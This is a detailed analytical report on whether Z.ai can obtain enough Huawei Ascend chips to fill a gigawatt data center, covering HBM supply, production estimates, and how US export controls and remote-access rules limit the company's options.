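The evidence is stronger that high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the tightest limit. An HBM maker etches tiny holes through memory wafers, fills them with metal to carry signals between layers, grinds the wafers to tens of microns thick and bonds the layers into a stack. One bad layer can spoil the stack, so if each layer had a 98% chance of surviving, only about 85% of eight-layer stacks would work.

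CXMT makes plenty of ordinary memory, but Epoch AI's figures imply that it uses less than a tenth of its wafers for HBM in 2026. Patel and colleagues wrote that CXMT could make tens of millions of HBM stacks a year with less than half its capacity, once it installed the equipment to convert its production lines.

That conversion is under way. In SemiAnalysis' more recent estimates, which Epoch AI uses, CXMT's HBM production grows from 5,000 wafers a month at the end of 2025 to 30,000 at the end of 2026. Much of this growth would come too late for the 2026 Ascends. Epoch AI assumes that five months pass between starting a memory wafer and finishing the AI chip, so a chip that Huawei completes in December would use memory that CXMT started in July.

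When packaging fails, Huawei may lose two good logic dies and all the scarce HBM attached to them. At the 80% success rate that Epoch AI assumes for earlier Ascends, making 320,000 working 950DTs would mean throwing away 80,000 failed ones and their 320,000 stacks of HBM.

Packaging is probably not the main limit for now, since Chinese firms such as JCET and Tongfu have decades of experience with it. It could become one as the chips grow. Huawei wants to double performance in each of the next two generations, but SMIC's manufacturing process will improve much more slowly, so Huawei has to fit more silicon into each package.

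### Where the estimate of 1.5 million comes from

Epoch AI built its 2026 estimate by working out how many chips Huawei could make with each source of memory:

| Chip | Source of memory | Chips in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | Slower memory, probably from CXMT | 750,000 |
| Ascend 910C | Foreign HBM left over from 2025 | 430,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | Chinese HBM | 240,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | HBM smuggled in 2026 | 80,000 |

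The calculation for the 910C starts with the 13 million foreign memory stacks that Chinese companies had acquired by the end of 2024. Epoch AI assumes Huawei got 80% of them, or 10.4 million. A 910B uses four stacks and a 910C uses eight. Allowing for packaging failures, Huawei's production in late 2024 and 2025 would have used about 7.6 million stacks, leaving 2.8 million, enough for 280,000 more 910Cs. Epoch AI adds another 150,000 chips because smuggled memory was probably used in place of some of the stockpile in 2025.

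The smuggling figures are the weakest part, and Epoch AI calls them highly speculative. It looked at the revenue of two Samsung distributors that analysts suspect of selling restricted memory to China. It counted their unusually high sales as smuggled HBM, priced at $15 per gigabyte, and assumed that Huawei received 80% of it.

The largest item in the table is a press figure for Huawei's planned shipments. Newswav's *Big Chinese tech firms scramble to secure Huawei AI chips* also says Huawei planned to ship about 750,000 units. Epoch AI notes that its total matches a *Wall Street Journal* report that Huawei expected to ship 1.5 million Ascends in 2026. The match is only modest support, because both totals may depend on what Huawei told people about its plans.

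Patel and colleagues had been far more pessimistic about 2026. They expected Chinese HBM to support only 250,000 to 300,000 910Cs that year, and said Huawei couldn't make even a million Ascends without more foreign memory. They estimated that Huawei shipped 507,000 Ascends in 2024, and their forecast of 805,000 for 2025 is almost the same as Epoch AI's estimate.

Epoch AI and Patel and colleagues mostly agree about Chinese HBM. Epoch AI puts the number of chips that use it at 240,000, slightly below the earlier forecast. The rest of its 1.5 million chips come from leftover stock, smuggling and, above all, the 950PR. That chip uses a slower kind of memory that Patel and colleagues had not expected Huawei to rely on.

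Other evidence suggests that fewer than 1.5 million chips will reach customers in 2026. Huxiu reported on 10 October that Huawei's rotating chairman, Eric Xu, said the 950PR was on the market only in modest quantities and 950DT supernodes were still in testing. He expected large deliveries of the 950DT to begin around the end of the year. These remarks are hard to reconcile with Huawei's statement in September that its 950 supernodes were already in large-scale commercial use.

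Sales forecasts are also hard to reconcile with 320,000 of the 950DTs. Wccftech's *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout* cites a *Financial Times* estimate that Huawei's AI chip revenue could reach $12 billion in 2026, mostly from the 950PR. At the prices Reuters reported, according to Huxiu's summary, 750,000 of the 950PRs would bring in about $7 billion to $9 billion, and 320,000 of the 950DTs alone would bring in nearly $12 billion. Huawei may make many of the 950DTs in 2026 and deliver them in 2027, though.

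Huawei's 1.5 million chips would have about as much computing capacity as 880,000 H100s. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to produce 5.9 million chips, equal to 23 million H100s. Huawei's total would be less than 4% of Nvidia's, and no more than 6% even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals. A few hundred thousand Ascends more or fewer would therefore matter a great deal to Z.ai but hardly change the comparison with Nvidia.

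### When the foreign memory runs out

Huawei will depend much more on CXMT from 2027, because its stockpile of foreign HBM will probably be gone by then. The forecasts put CXMT's HBM production at 55,000 wafer starts a month by the end of 2027 and 100,000 by the end of 2028. Using only Chinese HBM, Huawei could make chips equivalent to about a million H100s in 2028, roughly 1% of Nvidia's output. Chips with slower memory, like the 950PR, would add to that total.

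By 2028 the weakness of Huawei's chips will be a bigger part of the problem. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable HBM as Huawei gets from Chinese suppliers in 2026, but only 11 times as much in 2028. Over the same period, Nvidia's computing power per gigabyte of memory will rise from 2.7 times Huawei's to nine times. The gap in total memory bandwidth would be narrower than the gap in total computing power, with Huawei's 2028 output providing about 3% as much bandwidth as Nvidia's.

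Epoch AI also made a rougher calculation for 2030. It assumed that Chinese companies would start processing 2 million memory wafers a month, well above an existing estimate of 1.4 million, and use 30% of them for HBM. That would be 18 times as many HBM wafers as at the end of 2026. Huawei could then make chips equal to 12 million to 18 million H100s in a year, or 12–18% of Nvidia's expected output in 2028.

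The forecast supply of chips would provide as much computing as 25 to 38 full-gigawatt sites with Horinger's mix of chips. It would need less power than those sites, because the new chips should do more computing per watt. The forecast also depends on the memory and speed of the Ascend 980, whose specifications Huawei has not published. Somala and Bye expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia in both chip performance and total computing output through 2030.

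### How much of the supply one site would take

A gigawatt's share of production depends on the chips inside:

| Huawei's production | Output | Needed for a full gigawatt of IT power | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Ascends, 2025 | 800,000 | 665,000 | 83% |
| All Ascends, 2026 | 1.5 million | 665,000 | 44% |
| All computing, 2026 | 880,000 H100e | 476,000 H100e | 54% |
| All 950DTs, 2026 | 320,000 | 560,000 | 175% |
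| 950DTs with Chinese HBM, 2026 | 240,000 | 560,000 | 233% |

If the gigawatt is total facility power, with 25% overhead, the site needs about 530,000 older Ascends, or 35% of 2026 output. Either way, it would be a huge order for one customer. A site full of 950DTs would take almost two years of production at the 2026 rate, even if Huawei sold none to anyone else.

Partly filling the site is much more plausible. The first 100,000 chips would use about 15% of the gigawatt and only 7% of Huawei's estimated 2026 output. Z.ai could also buy some of them from other makers.

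### Who else wants the chips

The other buyers are large. The Information reported in 2026 that Alibaba, ByteDance and Tencent had together ordered hundreds of thousands of 950PRs so they could offer DeepSeek's V4 model through their cloud services and use it in their own products. Later that year, in August, Liang (2026) reported in *Huawei's Ascend 910C sold out in China* that Huawei had no more 910Cs to sell in the country.

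On 4 September, Bloomberg reported that DeepSeek planned to install at least 160,000 of Huawei's 950DT chips in Inner Mongolia. Bloomberg's sources said DeepSeek wanted more, but that shortages of memory and other parts would limit 950DT production to hundreds of thousands of chips in 2026. They thought Huawei might need more than a year to deliver the order. Сизов (2026), in *DeepSeek планує велике замовлення на чіпи штучного інтелекту від Huawei*, gives a long Ukrainian translation of the article.

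Epoch AI estimates that the 160,000 chips DeepSeek reportedly plans to buy would be half of all the 950DTs Huawei makes in 2026. Yet they would draw only about 285 megawatts at the power per chip that Epoch AI assumes for Horinger's next building. TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans 160,000-chip Huawei cluster in Inner Mongolia* (2026) notes that they would use only part of the planned gigawatt-scale site. DeepSeek is therefore facing the same problem that Z.ai would face in getting enough chips to fill its site, even though DeepSeek is well known and works closely with Huawei. According to 华侨网's *DeepSeek被曝将采购16万颗华为昇腾950DT* (2026), DeepSeek and Huawei worked together on the design of the Ascend supernode.

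Huawei also needs chips for its own data centers. The next building at Horinger would take about 76,000 950DTs, nearly a quarter of the estimated 2026 supply of 320,000. That building and DeepSeek's order would together take 236,000 chips, although Huawei may deliver many of them in 2027. Epoch AI mentions an unconfirmed report that the campus could eventually have as many as 50 buildings.

Shilov reported in September that Huawei had shelved a global rollout of its AI chips because of demand in China. Xu later said that Ascend production fell far short of what China needed and that Huawei had no plan for a full expansion abroad. He urged suppliers to work faster and make more. But Bloomberg's sources said Huawei was trying to export only small numbers, so keeping those chips in China won't free many for Z.ai.

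The shortage has pushed up prices. Reuters reported on 10 September that quotes for a 950DT card had risen 20–50% in two months, to more than 250,000 yuan (about $37,000), and that the 950PR had risen from about 60,000 yuan at the start of the year to more than 80,000. These are asking prices, and buyers may have paid different amounts. At 250,000 yuan each, enough 950DTs to fill a 1-gigawatt site would cost about $21 billion, more than twice what Z.ai had raised from share sales. The higher price would also give the 950DT only about half as much memory bandwidth per dollar as an Nvidia B300, instead of the same amount.

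Government spending could increase demand further. Beijing's draft plan calls for spending about 2 trillion yuan (roughly $290 billion) over five years, with at least 80% Chinese technology. If all that money went into sites that cost as much per megawatt as Horinger, it would pay for nearly 8 gigawatts. Filling those sites with similar chips would take about a million Ascends a year, two-thirds of Huawei's 2026 output.

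### What other Chinese makers can add

Huawei's competitors are growing too, but they are much smaller. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of the computing capacity in Chinese-made AI chips. If that share held in 2026, the other makers would add the equivalent of about 220,000 H100s, less than half the capacity of a gigawatt of older Ascend chips.

Chinese suppliers other than Huawei may have a larger share of revenue. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China's AI chip crown in 2026* cites a Morgan Stanley estimate that Chinese AI chip suppliers would sell about $21 billion of chips in 2026. Subtracting the *Financial Times*' $12 billion for Huawei leaves $9 billion, or 43%, for the other suppliers. This is only a rough indication because the two estimates may count different products.

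Reuters reported that Iluvatar had doubled its 2026 shipments to ByteDance to 100,000 chips, partly by sending it chips Iluvatar had planned to use itself. That suggests Iluvatar has few left for a new customer. Its shipments to ByteDance alone approach Cambricon's estimated 2025 total of about 142,000 chips.

Cambricon, Baidu, Alibaba and Biren also compete with Huawei for Chinese HBM. Epoch AI assumes that Huawei's share of CXMT's supply will fall from 75% in 2026 to 65% in 2028, so some of the growth at other makers would use memory that Huawei could otherwise have had. Z.ai develops software for several kinds of chip, which helps it buy whatever is available but doesn't increase China's total supply.

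### Faster to build than to fill

China has far fewer problems with buildings and electricity. Everlyn and colleagues describe its data center industry as largely free of the power constraints, labour shortages and public protests that slow construction elsewhere. Builders can finish 100-megawatt sites within a year, partly because they use prefabricated modules. Tencent was already using its third generation of modular designs in 2014.

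The power grid is expanding as well. China's grid companies spent 24% more than planned in the five years to 2025, and they intend to raise spending by another 40%, to more than 5 trillion yuan, between 2026 and 2030. The new total is two and a half times the amount in Beijing's draft plan, though the grid serves the whole economy.

Everlyn and colleagues count about 20 gigawatts of new Chinese data centers with scheduled completion dates and another 30 gigawatts of announced projects. At the same power per chip as Horinger, all the Ascend chips Huawei makes in 2026 would fill only about 2.3 gigawatts. At that rate, Huawei would need almost nine years to fill the scheduled sites. Many of those sites will hold ordinary servers or other companies' chips, so the chip shortfall is smaller than these figures suggest, but construction clearly isn't limiting Chinese AI computing.

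Empty data centers are also common in China because the industry grew up serving many small customers and built too much space for them. Vacancy rates are high even though capacity for AI is short. An empty building may therefore lack the dense power supply and cooling that AI chips need, as well as the chips themselves.

Tom's Hardware's claim that China can build the shell of a gigawatt site faster than it can make the chips is not literally true of a single site. Huawei could make 665,000 Ascends in a little over five months at its estimated 2026 rate, less time than builders usually need for 100 megawatts. The claim makes more sense for one customer with a limited share of the chips:

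| Share of Huawei's 2026 output | Chips a year | Time to fill a gigawatt |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 75,000 | 8.9 years |
| 10% | 150,000 | 4.4 years |
| 20% | 300,000 | 2.2 years |
| 100% | 1.5 million | 5 months |

Z.ai was using about 100,000 Chinese chips to serve one model in August and was reportedly adding more than 50,000. These chips may not all be Ascends, and Z.ai probably didn't acquire them all in one year. If it could add 150,000 a year, it would need more than four years to fill the site, though it would need less time if Huawei's output grows as planned. By then Huawei would have released several new generations of chips, and Z.ai might gain more computing power by replacing its oldest Ascends than by filling the last empty racks.

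## What US export controls keep from Z.ai

Z.ai depends on the limited supply of Chinese chips because it can't lawfully buy Nvidia's. Some US rules restrict certain types of chip for every buyer in China, and others apply to Z.ai by name. The US also restricts the machines and memory that Z.ai's Chinese suppliers need. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issues all these rules.

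### Limits on chips

The US began restricting AI chip sales to China in October 2022. A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) changed the thresholds that decide which chips need a licence. The main measure is total processing performance (TPP):

TPP = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

If a chip can use several number formats, the highest result counts. An H100 does about 1,980 trillion 8-bit operations per second, so its TPP is about 15,800. A data center chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more needs a licence to be exported to China.

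To cover smaller chips that buyers could combine into powerful systems, BIS also uses "performance density", which is TPP divided by the chip's area in square millimetres. A chip generally needs a licence if its TPP is at least 2,400 and its density is at least 1.6, or if its TPP is at least 1,600 and its density is at least 3.2.

Nvidia's H20 has a TPP of about 2,370 and a density of about 2.9, just below both limits. Neither measure counts memory bandwidth, so Nvidia could keep the chip's bandwidth high. In April 2025 Nvidia disclosed that the US government would still require a licence to export the H20.

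Until January 2026, officials normally refused applications to sell the faster chips to China, under a policy called "presumption of denial". The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced this with case-by-case review for chips with a TPP below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes per second. According to JD Supra, the change carried out President Trump's December 2025 promise to allow sales of Nvidia's H200 in return for a 25% fee to the government.

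| Chip | TPP | Memory bandwidth | US policy on sales to China from January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H20 | about 2,370 | 4,000 GB/s | Licence needed, but the January rule doesn't name the chip |
| Nvidia H200 | about 15,800 | 4,800 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| AMD MI325X | about 20,900 | 6,000 GB/s | Case-by-case review |
| Nvidia B300 | about 54,000 | 8,000 GB/s | Presumption of denial |

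Huawei's Ascend 910C would have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 12,000, so the US was offering some Chinese companies a faster chip than the chips probably used at the gigawatt site.

Under the offer, an independent American laboratory has to test samples from each shipment, and the exporter must show that the sales won't delay orders from US customers. Total sales of a product to China also can't exceed half of its US sales, measured by computing capacity. The H20 probably fails the sales limit, because a chip made for China has almost no US sales.

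### The Entity List

BIS added ten Zhipu companies to its Entity List on 16 January 2025. Its notice in the Federal Register (2025) states that the companies "advance the People's Republic of China's military modernization" by developing and integrating advanced AI research. The notice cites no particular contract, customer or military project.

Because of the listing, anyone who wants to supply Z.ai with any item subject to US export regulations, not just AI chips, needs a licence, again with a presumption of denial. The regulations cover American goods wherever they are and many foreign goods made with American technology, so they cover Nvidia's chips even though TSMC makes them in Taiwan. The restriction also applies to transfers within China, so a Chinese dealer would break US law by selling Z.ai second-hand Nvidia chips without a licence.

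A committee from several US government departments decides who is on the list. It can add a company by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

The day before the listing took effect, Z.ai said on WeChat that the decision lacked a factual basis, according to Yicai's *China's Zhipu AI Says Being on US Trade Blacklist Won't Have Big Business Impact*. It also said the listing would not significantly affect its business because it had "all the core tech it needs" to develop models. Z.ai may have had the software and expertise it needed, but about a year later it ran short of computing power.

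Z.ai can't get around the chip limits by buying through a foreign subsidiary. BIS confirmed on 31 May 2026 that the licence requirement for advanced chips also applies to Chinese companies' subsidiaries abroad, according to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026). The January rule also keeps the presumption of denial for those subsidiaries.

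For other American goods, an unlisted subsidiary may have had more freedom. In September 2025 BIS extended the Entity List restrictions to companies at least half owned by listed ones, but then suspended the change until 9 November 2026, according to a later notice in the Federal Register (2025). If the change took effect again on schedule, the subsidiary came under the same restrictions as its parent.

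### Why H200 licences don't help Z.ai

The January rule excludes companies on the Entity List. To get case-by-case review, the exporter must certify that no listed company is a party to the sale and that none will get remote access to the chips. Alibaba, for example, could apply to receive H200s but could not rent them to Z.ai.

The exclusion also covers models. A cloud company that buys H200s must not give a listed company remote access to "any algorithm trained on" them. Z.ai's Chinese competitors could therefore have gained from the policy while Z.ai got nothing.

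Li (2026) reported in July that the US had licensed more buyers in China for Nvidia's H200 chips but that deliveries were still negligible (*US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal*). Washington was only partly responsible for the delays. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, had pressed staff to approve H200 sales faster, according to three people cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*.

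Beijing was also holding back purchases. In July 2025 China's internet regulator summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks in the H20. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) reports that by August 2026 the Chinese government was approving H200 imports one case at a time, and ByteDance and Tencent had received their first deliveries. The US was thought to allow each company up to 100,000 chips, but most had to stay outside mainland China. That is hard to reconcile with the January rule, which offers case-by-case review only for chips going to users in China and Macau.

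Nvidia's sales to China of licensed chips from the H200's generation then rose to $2.4 billion in the quarter that ended on 25 October, according to Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), which carries a Reuters report. At an assumed price of $30,000 each, that would be about 80,000 chips, with as much computing capacity as Huawei's whole Horinger campus.

On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company was no longer shipping these chips to China and had no current plans to resume. She gave no reason. Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026) reports that China was already refusing most deliveries. It cites Jacob Feldgoise, a researcher at Georgetown University, who says Beijing would rather create demand for Chinese chips than keep relying on better ones from Nvidia.

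Z.ai would therefore have trouble getting H200s even if the US took it off the Entity List. It would need a US licence and permission from Beijing, and Nvidia would have to decide to start shipping again.

### Limits on its suppliers

A Chinese chip company can sell to Z.ai without a US licence if the chips contain nothing that US rules cover. The US instead restricts what the company can buy. Huawei has been on the Entity List since 2019, according to BusinessWorld.

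In December 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added controls on more chipmaking machines and on high-bandwidth memory (HBM). The memory controls apply to stacks with a bandwidth of more than 2 gigabytes per second per square millimetre, which covered every HBM product then being made. Samsung and SK Hynix also need licences to sell HBM to China because their factories use American technology, so Huawei's remaining foreign memory comes from stockpiles and smuggling.

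US export controls reach far up the supply chain. The January 2025 notice that listed Zhipu also listed RSLaser, a Beijing firm that was helping to develop lithography technology for advanced Chinese chip factories. If such firms succeed, SMIC will depend less on machines from ASML.

Chinese chip designers also have trouble using factories abroad. Foreign manufacturers must presume that an advanced chip is a restricted data center chip unless they can show otherwise. New rules in November 2026 left them fewer ways to prove this when the designer or its parent company is in a restricted country, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). A company such as Moore Threads therefore can't easily have TSMC make the chips it sells to Z.ai.

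### Renting Nvidia chips abroad

For the most part, Chinese chips are the only new AI chips Z.ai can lawfully buy for a data center in China, but it can also rent computing.

BIS concluded in 2009 and again in 2014 that providing computing power over a network is not an export. US rules therefore did not stop data centers abroad from renting Nvidia chips to customers in China, even chips that no one could legally ship to them, according to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

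The BIS opinions depended on what counts as an export, not on who the customer was, so they probably covered companies on the Entity List too. A data center that bought chips specifically for Z.ai would have been in a weaker legal position, because the Entity List applies whenever a listed company is a party to a transaction. US officials knew about the rentals by August 2026, when an agency was mapping how Chinese companies legally rented Nvidia chips overseas, according to *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026).

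The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), which took effect on 19 November, greatly narrowed this option. Exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data center worldwide that they know will give Chinese companies "a significant volume of computing power". A data center that already has the chips also needs a licence to start giving Chinese companies that much. BIS reviews these applications case by case. The rule exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those of online shops, but this doesn't help a developer of language models.

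"Significant" means a total TPP of more than 12 million, in one data center or several that work together as one. That is about 760 H100s or 220 B300s. Pre-training GLM-5 on 760 H100s at 40% utilization would take almost nine months. Z.ai could still use that many chips for experiments, some post-training or serving customers abroad.

It might also rent from several unconnected data centers and stay below the limit at each. Morrison Foerster, which advises companies on the rules, expects the threshold and the method for adding up capacity to be important issues in the public comments, which are due by 19 January 2027.

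Data centers that were already providing more than the limit have 90 days, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence to continue. Those serving Z.ai would probably find this harder than most, since BIS already refuses by default to license anything Z.ai tries to buy. BIS now also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, with an exception for American companies. That will make it harder for local companies to build data centers to rent out.

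The legal status of earlier rentals is less clear than the old opinions suggest. Morrison Foerster writes that the November rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about data centers that had already given Chinese companies remote access.

| Way to get Nvidia computing | Chinese company not on the Entity List | Z.ai |
|---|---|---|
| Buy H200s for use in China | Needs a US licence and Beijing's approval; Nvidia has stopped shipping | Excluded |
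| Rent licensed H200s from another Chinese company | Allowed if the exporter discloses the user and meets the conditions | Excluded |
| Buy B300s, in China or through a subsidiary abroad | Presumption of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Rent up to 12 million TPP abroad | No licence needed under the November rule | Probably the same |
| Rent more than that abroad | Data center needs a licence, reviewed case by case | The same, but probably with a lower chance of approval |
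| Keep using chips it acquired lawfully before 2025 | Allowed | Allowed |

Even using Chinese chips may break US rules. In May 2025 BIS warned that using Huawei's Ascend 910B, 910C or 910D risked doing so, because Huawei had probably designed or made the chips in violation of US controls. The US has little power to enforce these rules inside China, and Z.ai has less to lose than most companies because it is already on the Entity List.

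### Older chips and smuggling

Z.ai can keep using the Nvidia chips it already had when the US listed it. The January 2025 notice restricts new supplies, but allowed shipments already on their way to arrive until 18 February 2025. Z.ai could lawfully have bought H20s until then. It could also have bought H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips, until the US tightened its limits in late 2023. Replacement parts from Nvidia would need a licence, so its stock of Nvidia chips will shrink as they fail.

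The public record doesn't show how many of these chips Z.ai has. The best evidence that it used some is the CUDA testing described in its GLM-5 technical report, though it could have rented the chips.

Smuggled chips are another possibility. Technopolis News writes that every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on Nvidia's Grace Blackwell chips, which the US has never allowed Nvidia to sell to China. It gives no details about GLM. Dan Fisher-Owens, an export lawyer it cites, says the training may have happened in data centers outside China. In that case, the developers could have used the chips without smuggling them.

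American lawmakers are examining whether officials mishandled the Megaspeed case, an inquiry into the diversion of Nvidia chips through Singapore, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026). The article doesn't connect Z.ai with the case.

### Does Z.ai rent abroad?

Z.ai leases some of its computing, but accounts of its August call with investors don't say where. The most direct evidence that it rents abroad is The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026), which reported on 26 November that the November rule's limits on overseas data centers were helping to delay Z.ai's next flagship, GLM-5.5. The rule could hardly slow Z.ai's work unless the company was renting a lot of foreign computing or planning to.

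But the article also blames OpenAI and Anthropic for making distillation harder. Distillation means training a model on the answers of a stronger one, and it doesn't depend on where a developer's chips are. The timing also makes it doubtful that the rule was the main cause, since it had been in force for only a week and existing providers had until February to get licences. The rule could have delayed GLM-5.5 already only if providers had cut Z.ai off early or refused to sign new contracts.

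If Z.ai was renting large numbers of Nvidia chips abroad, it will have to replace many of them by mid-February 2027 unless its providers get licences. The gigawatt site would be an obvious place to move the work, but Z.ai would first have to adapt its training software to the Chinese chips there.

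## Whether the site shows that export controls are failing

Commentators drew opposite conclusions from the July report. The Next Web called the site one of the clearest signs yet that China's effort to build around the US controls was working. Tom's Hardware pointed out that Chinese chips do less computing per gigawatt and that China can't make them fast enough. Part of the disagreement is about what the controls are supposed to achieve.

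### What the controls are for

Critics often assume that Washington wanted to stop Chinese companies from building frontier models, those about as capable as the best in the world, which would make every strong Chinese model a failure of the policy. Defenders of the controls usually describe a more limited goal. McGuire writes in *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a paper for the Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), that the goal is to maximize the American lead by making it hard for China to develop or run AI models at scale.

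In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), Barath Harithas argues that the controls should make frontier AI so expensive to enter that China can't keep up by patching together whatever chips it can find. An earlier CSIS paper, *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, says that controls can "at best slow and disrupt" Chinese efforts. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (2025) gives the most weight to each country's total computing power.

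The site is different evidence for each of these aims:

| Possible aim | What would count against the controls | What the site adds |
|---|---|---|
| Stop Chinese companies from training frontier models | A frontier model pre-trained entirely on Chinese chips | Nothing yet, since no public report links a released GLM model to the site |
| Slow them down | Large training clusters of Chinese chips arriving soon | A little, if Z.ai can fill the site within a year or two |
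| Raise their costs | Chinese chips doing the same work for the same money and power | Some support for the controls, because Z.ai needs more chips and power |
| Keep a large lead in total computing | China's total growing faster than America's | Very little, since a full site would equal about 2% of Nvidia's 2026 output |

Stopping China from developing frontier models altogether already looks unrealistic. Cunningham estimates that about 27,000 of Huawei's Ascend 950DT chips could pre-train a model like Moonshot's Kimi K3 in 90 days. They would draw roughly 50 megawatts, a twentieth of the site's 1-gigawatt capacity. Developing such a model takes several times as much computing as the final training run, but would still need only a fraction of the site.

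The controls could still slow China down if training runs keep growing. McGuire reports that the computing used for a frontier training run has grown 4.2-fold a year since 2018. After two more years at that rate, a run that now needs 27,000 chips would need about 475,000 of the same chips, which would draw around 860 megawatts. Z.ai's whole site would then be just big enough for one final training run, if the chips could work together efficiently at that scale. Better chips and more efficient model designs would reduce the number of chips needed, so this is more an illustration of Harithas's argument than a forecast.

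### The argument that the controls backfire

Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that the controls help Chinese chipmakers. In October 2025 he said that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to zero, and that he couldn't "imagine any policymaker thinking that that's a good idea" (Ma, 2025, *Jensen Huang says Nvidia went from 95% market share in China*). He later said that conceding the market had "already largely backfired" (Tom's Hardware, *Jensen says Nvidia now has 'zero percent' market share in China*). By May 2026 he was saying that Nvidia had "largely conceded" China to Huawei (eWeek, 2026, *Jensen Huang*).

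He made the same case to Congress on 1 December. ABC News' *Jensen Huang has argued chip sales to China will help the US* (2026), an Associated Press story, explains his reasoning. If Chinese companies can buy American chips, they will come to depend on American technology. If they can't, they will buy from Chinese chipmakers, which will use the money to improve their products and eventually compete with Nvidia abroad.

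Z.ai is a good example of this argument's captive customer, because the Entity List leaves it with almost no one else to buy from. Filling the site with 950DTs at September's asking prices would cost more than Huawei's forecast revenue from all its AI chips in 2026.

But Huawei can't make enough chips for the customers it already has, so in the short run another captive customer raises its prices more than its output. The extra profit could pay for better designs, software and factories, so Huang's argument is stronger over five or ten years than for 2026. His argument also applies mainly to controls on chip sales. Controls on chipmaking machines have the opposite effect, because they make it harder for Huawei and its suppliers to turn money into production.

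Huang has an obvious interest in the outcome. In 2025 he described China as a $50 billion AI market that was "effectively closed" to American companies. His advocacy has come under more scrutiny since November 2026, when he resigned over a relationship with a woman reportedly linked to Chinese intelligence. Nvidia reinstated him 11 days later. Catherine Thorbecke writes in *Everything Jensen Huang said about China is out the window* (The Straits Times, 2026) that commercial self-interest used to be an easy explanation for his views.

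People who don't sell chips make the argument too. Mueller, who directs the Internet Governance Project, argues in *Jensen Huang saga hides America's big chip blunder* that Washington is creating the rival it fears by pushing Chinese companies toward local suppliers. He thinks the scandal has distracted people from asking whether the controls work. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* describes a similar effect on China's AI developers as well as its chipmakers, saying that the "blockade has paradoxically become a catalyst".

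The developers have learned to design around weaker chips. Cunningham describes how Meituan designed LongCat 2.0 to suit its chips. The model compares each token with only some of the earlier ones, which reduces the amount of calculation. A block of 135 billion parameters stores common patterns of tokens, so the chips can look them up instead of calculating them. Meituan also divided the training work among its chips in six ways.

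*China's Moonshot, Z.AI, and DeepSeek are challenging U.S. AI labs* (Gordon, 2026) quotes the consultant Paul Triolo saying that training a model of this size on Chinese hardware "would have been inconceivable in October 2022", when the chip controls began. Cunningham concludes more cautiously that the controls still slow Chinese developers and raise their costs, but may increasingly influence how they design models rather than whether they can build them.

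### The argument that the controls work

McGuire considers Huawei "evidence that the controls are working" because he sees it falling further behind. He calculated that the best American chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's best and would be 17 times as powerful by the second half of 2027. He also noted that, under Huawei's own plans, its 2026 chips would do less arithmetic than the 910C.

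His production forecasts allow a useful test, because newer estimates are available:

| | McGuire's middle case | McGuire's high case | Epoch AI's later estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei AI chips, 2025 | 400,000 | 800,000 | 800,000 |
| Huawei AI chips, 2026 | 1 million | 2 million | 1.5 million |

Huawei made about twice as many chips in 2025 as he considered most likely, but his main conclusion held up. He expected Huawei to produce only about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 even in his high case, and Epoch AI's estimate is slightly below that. His forecast of a 17-fold gap between individual chips may prove too high, since Huawei has moved up its next generations of chips.

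Some of Huawei's output came from a failure to enforce the controls. Patel and colleagues write that its production in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without the dies that TSMC made for it in violation of the controls. RAND estimates that those dies gave China the computing power of about a million H100s, far more than it got from smuggling, then estimated at tens of thousands of chips.

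Blablová and Rahman (2025) argue in an Epoch AI newsletter, *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*, that the controls make frontier AI much more expensive for China but not impossible. They attribute this to low chip output and Huawei's less reliable software, and expect China to be at a substantial disadvantage for at least the rest of the decade.

The extra cost is hard to pin down. George Chen, a partner at the consultancy the Asia Group, told Gordon that a Chinese company could buy ten local chips for the price of one from Nvidia. At the list prices Epoch AI assumes, the company could buy only two 950DTs for the price of one B300, and at the prices sellers quoted in September, it could buy about one. Chen may have been thinking of cheaper Chinese chips or of the price of smuggled Nvidia chips.

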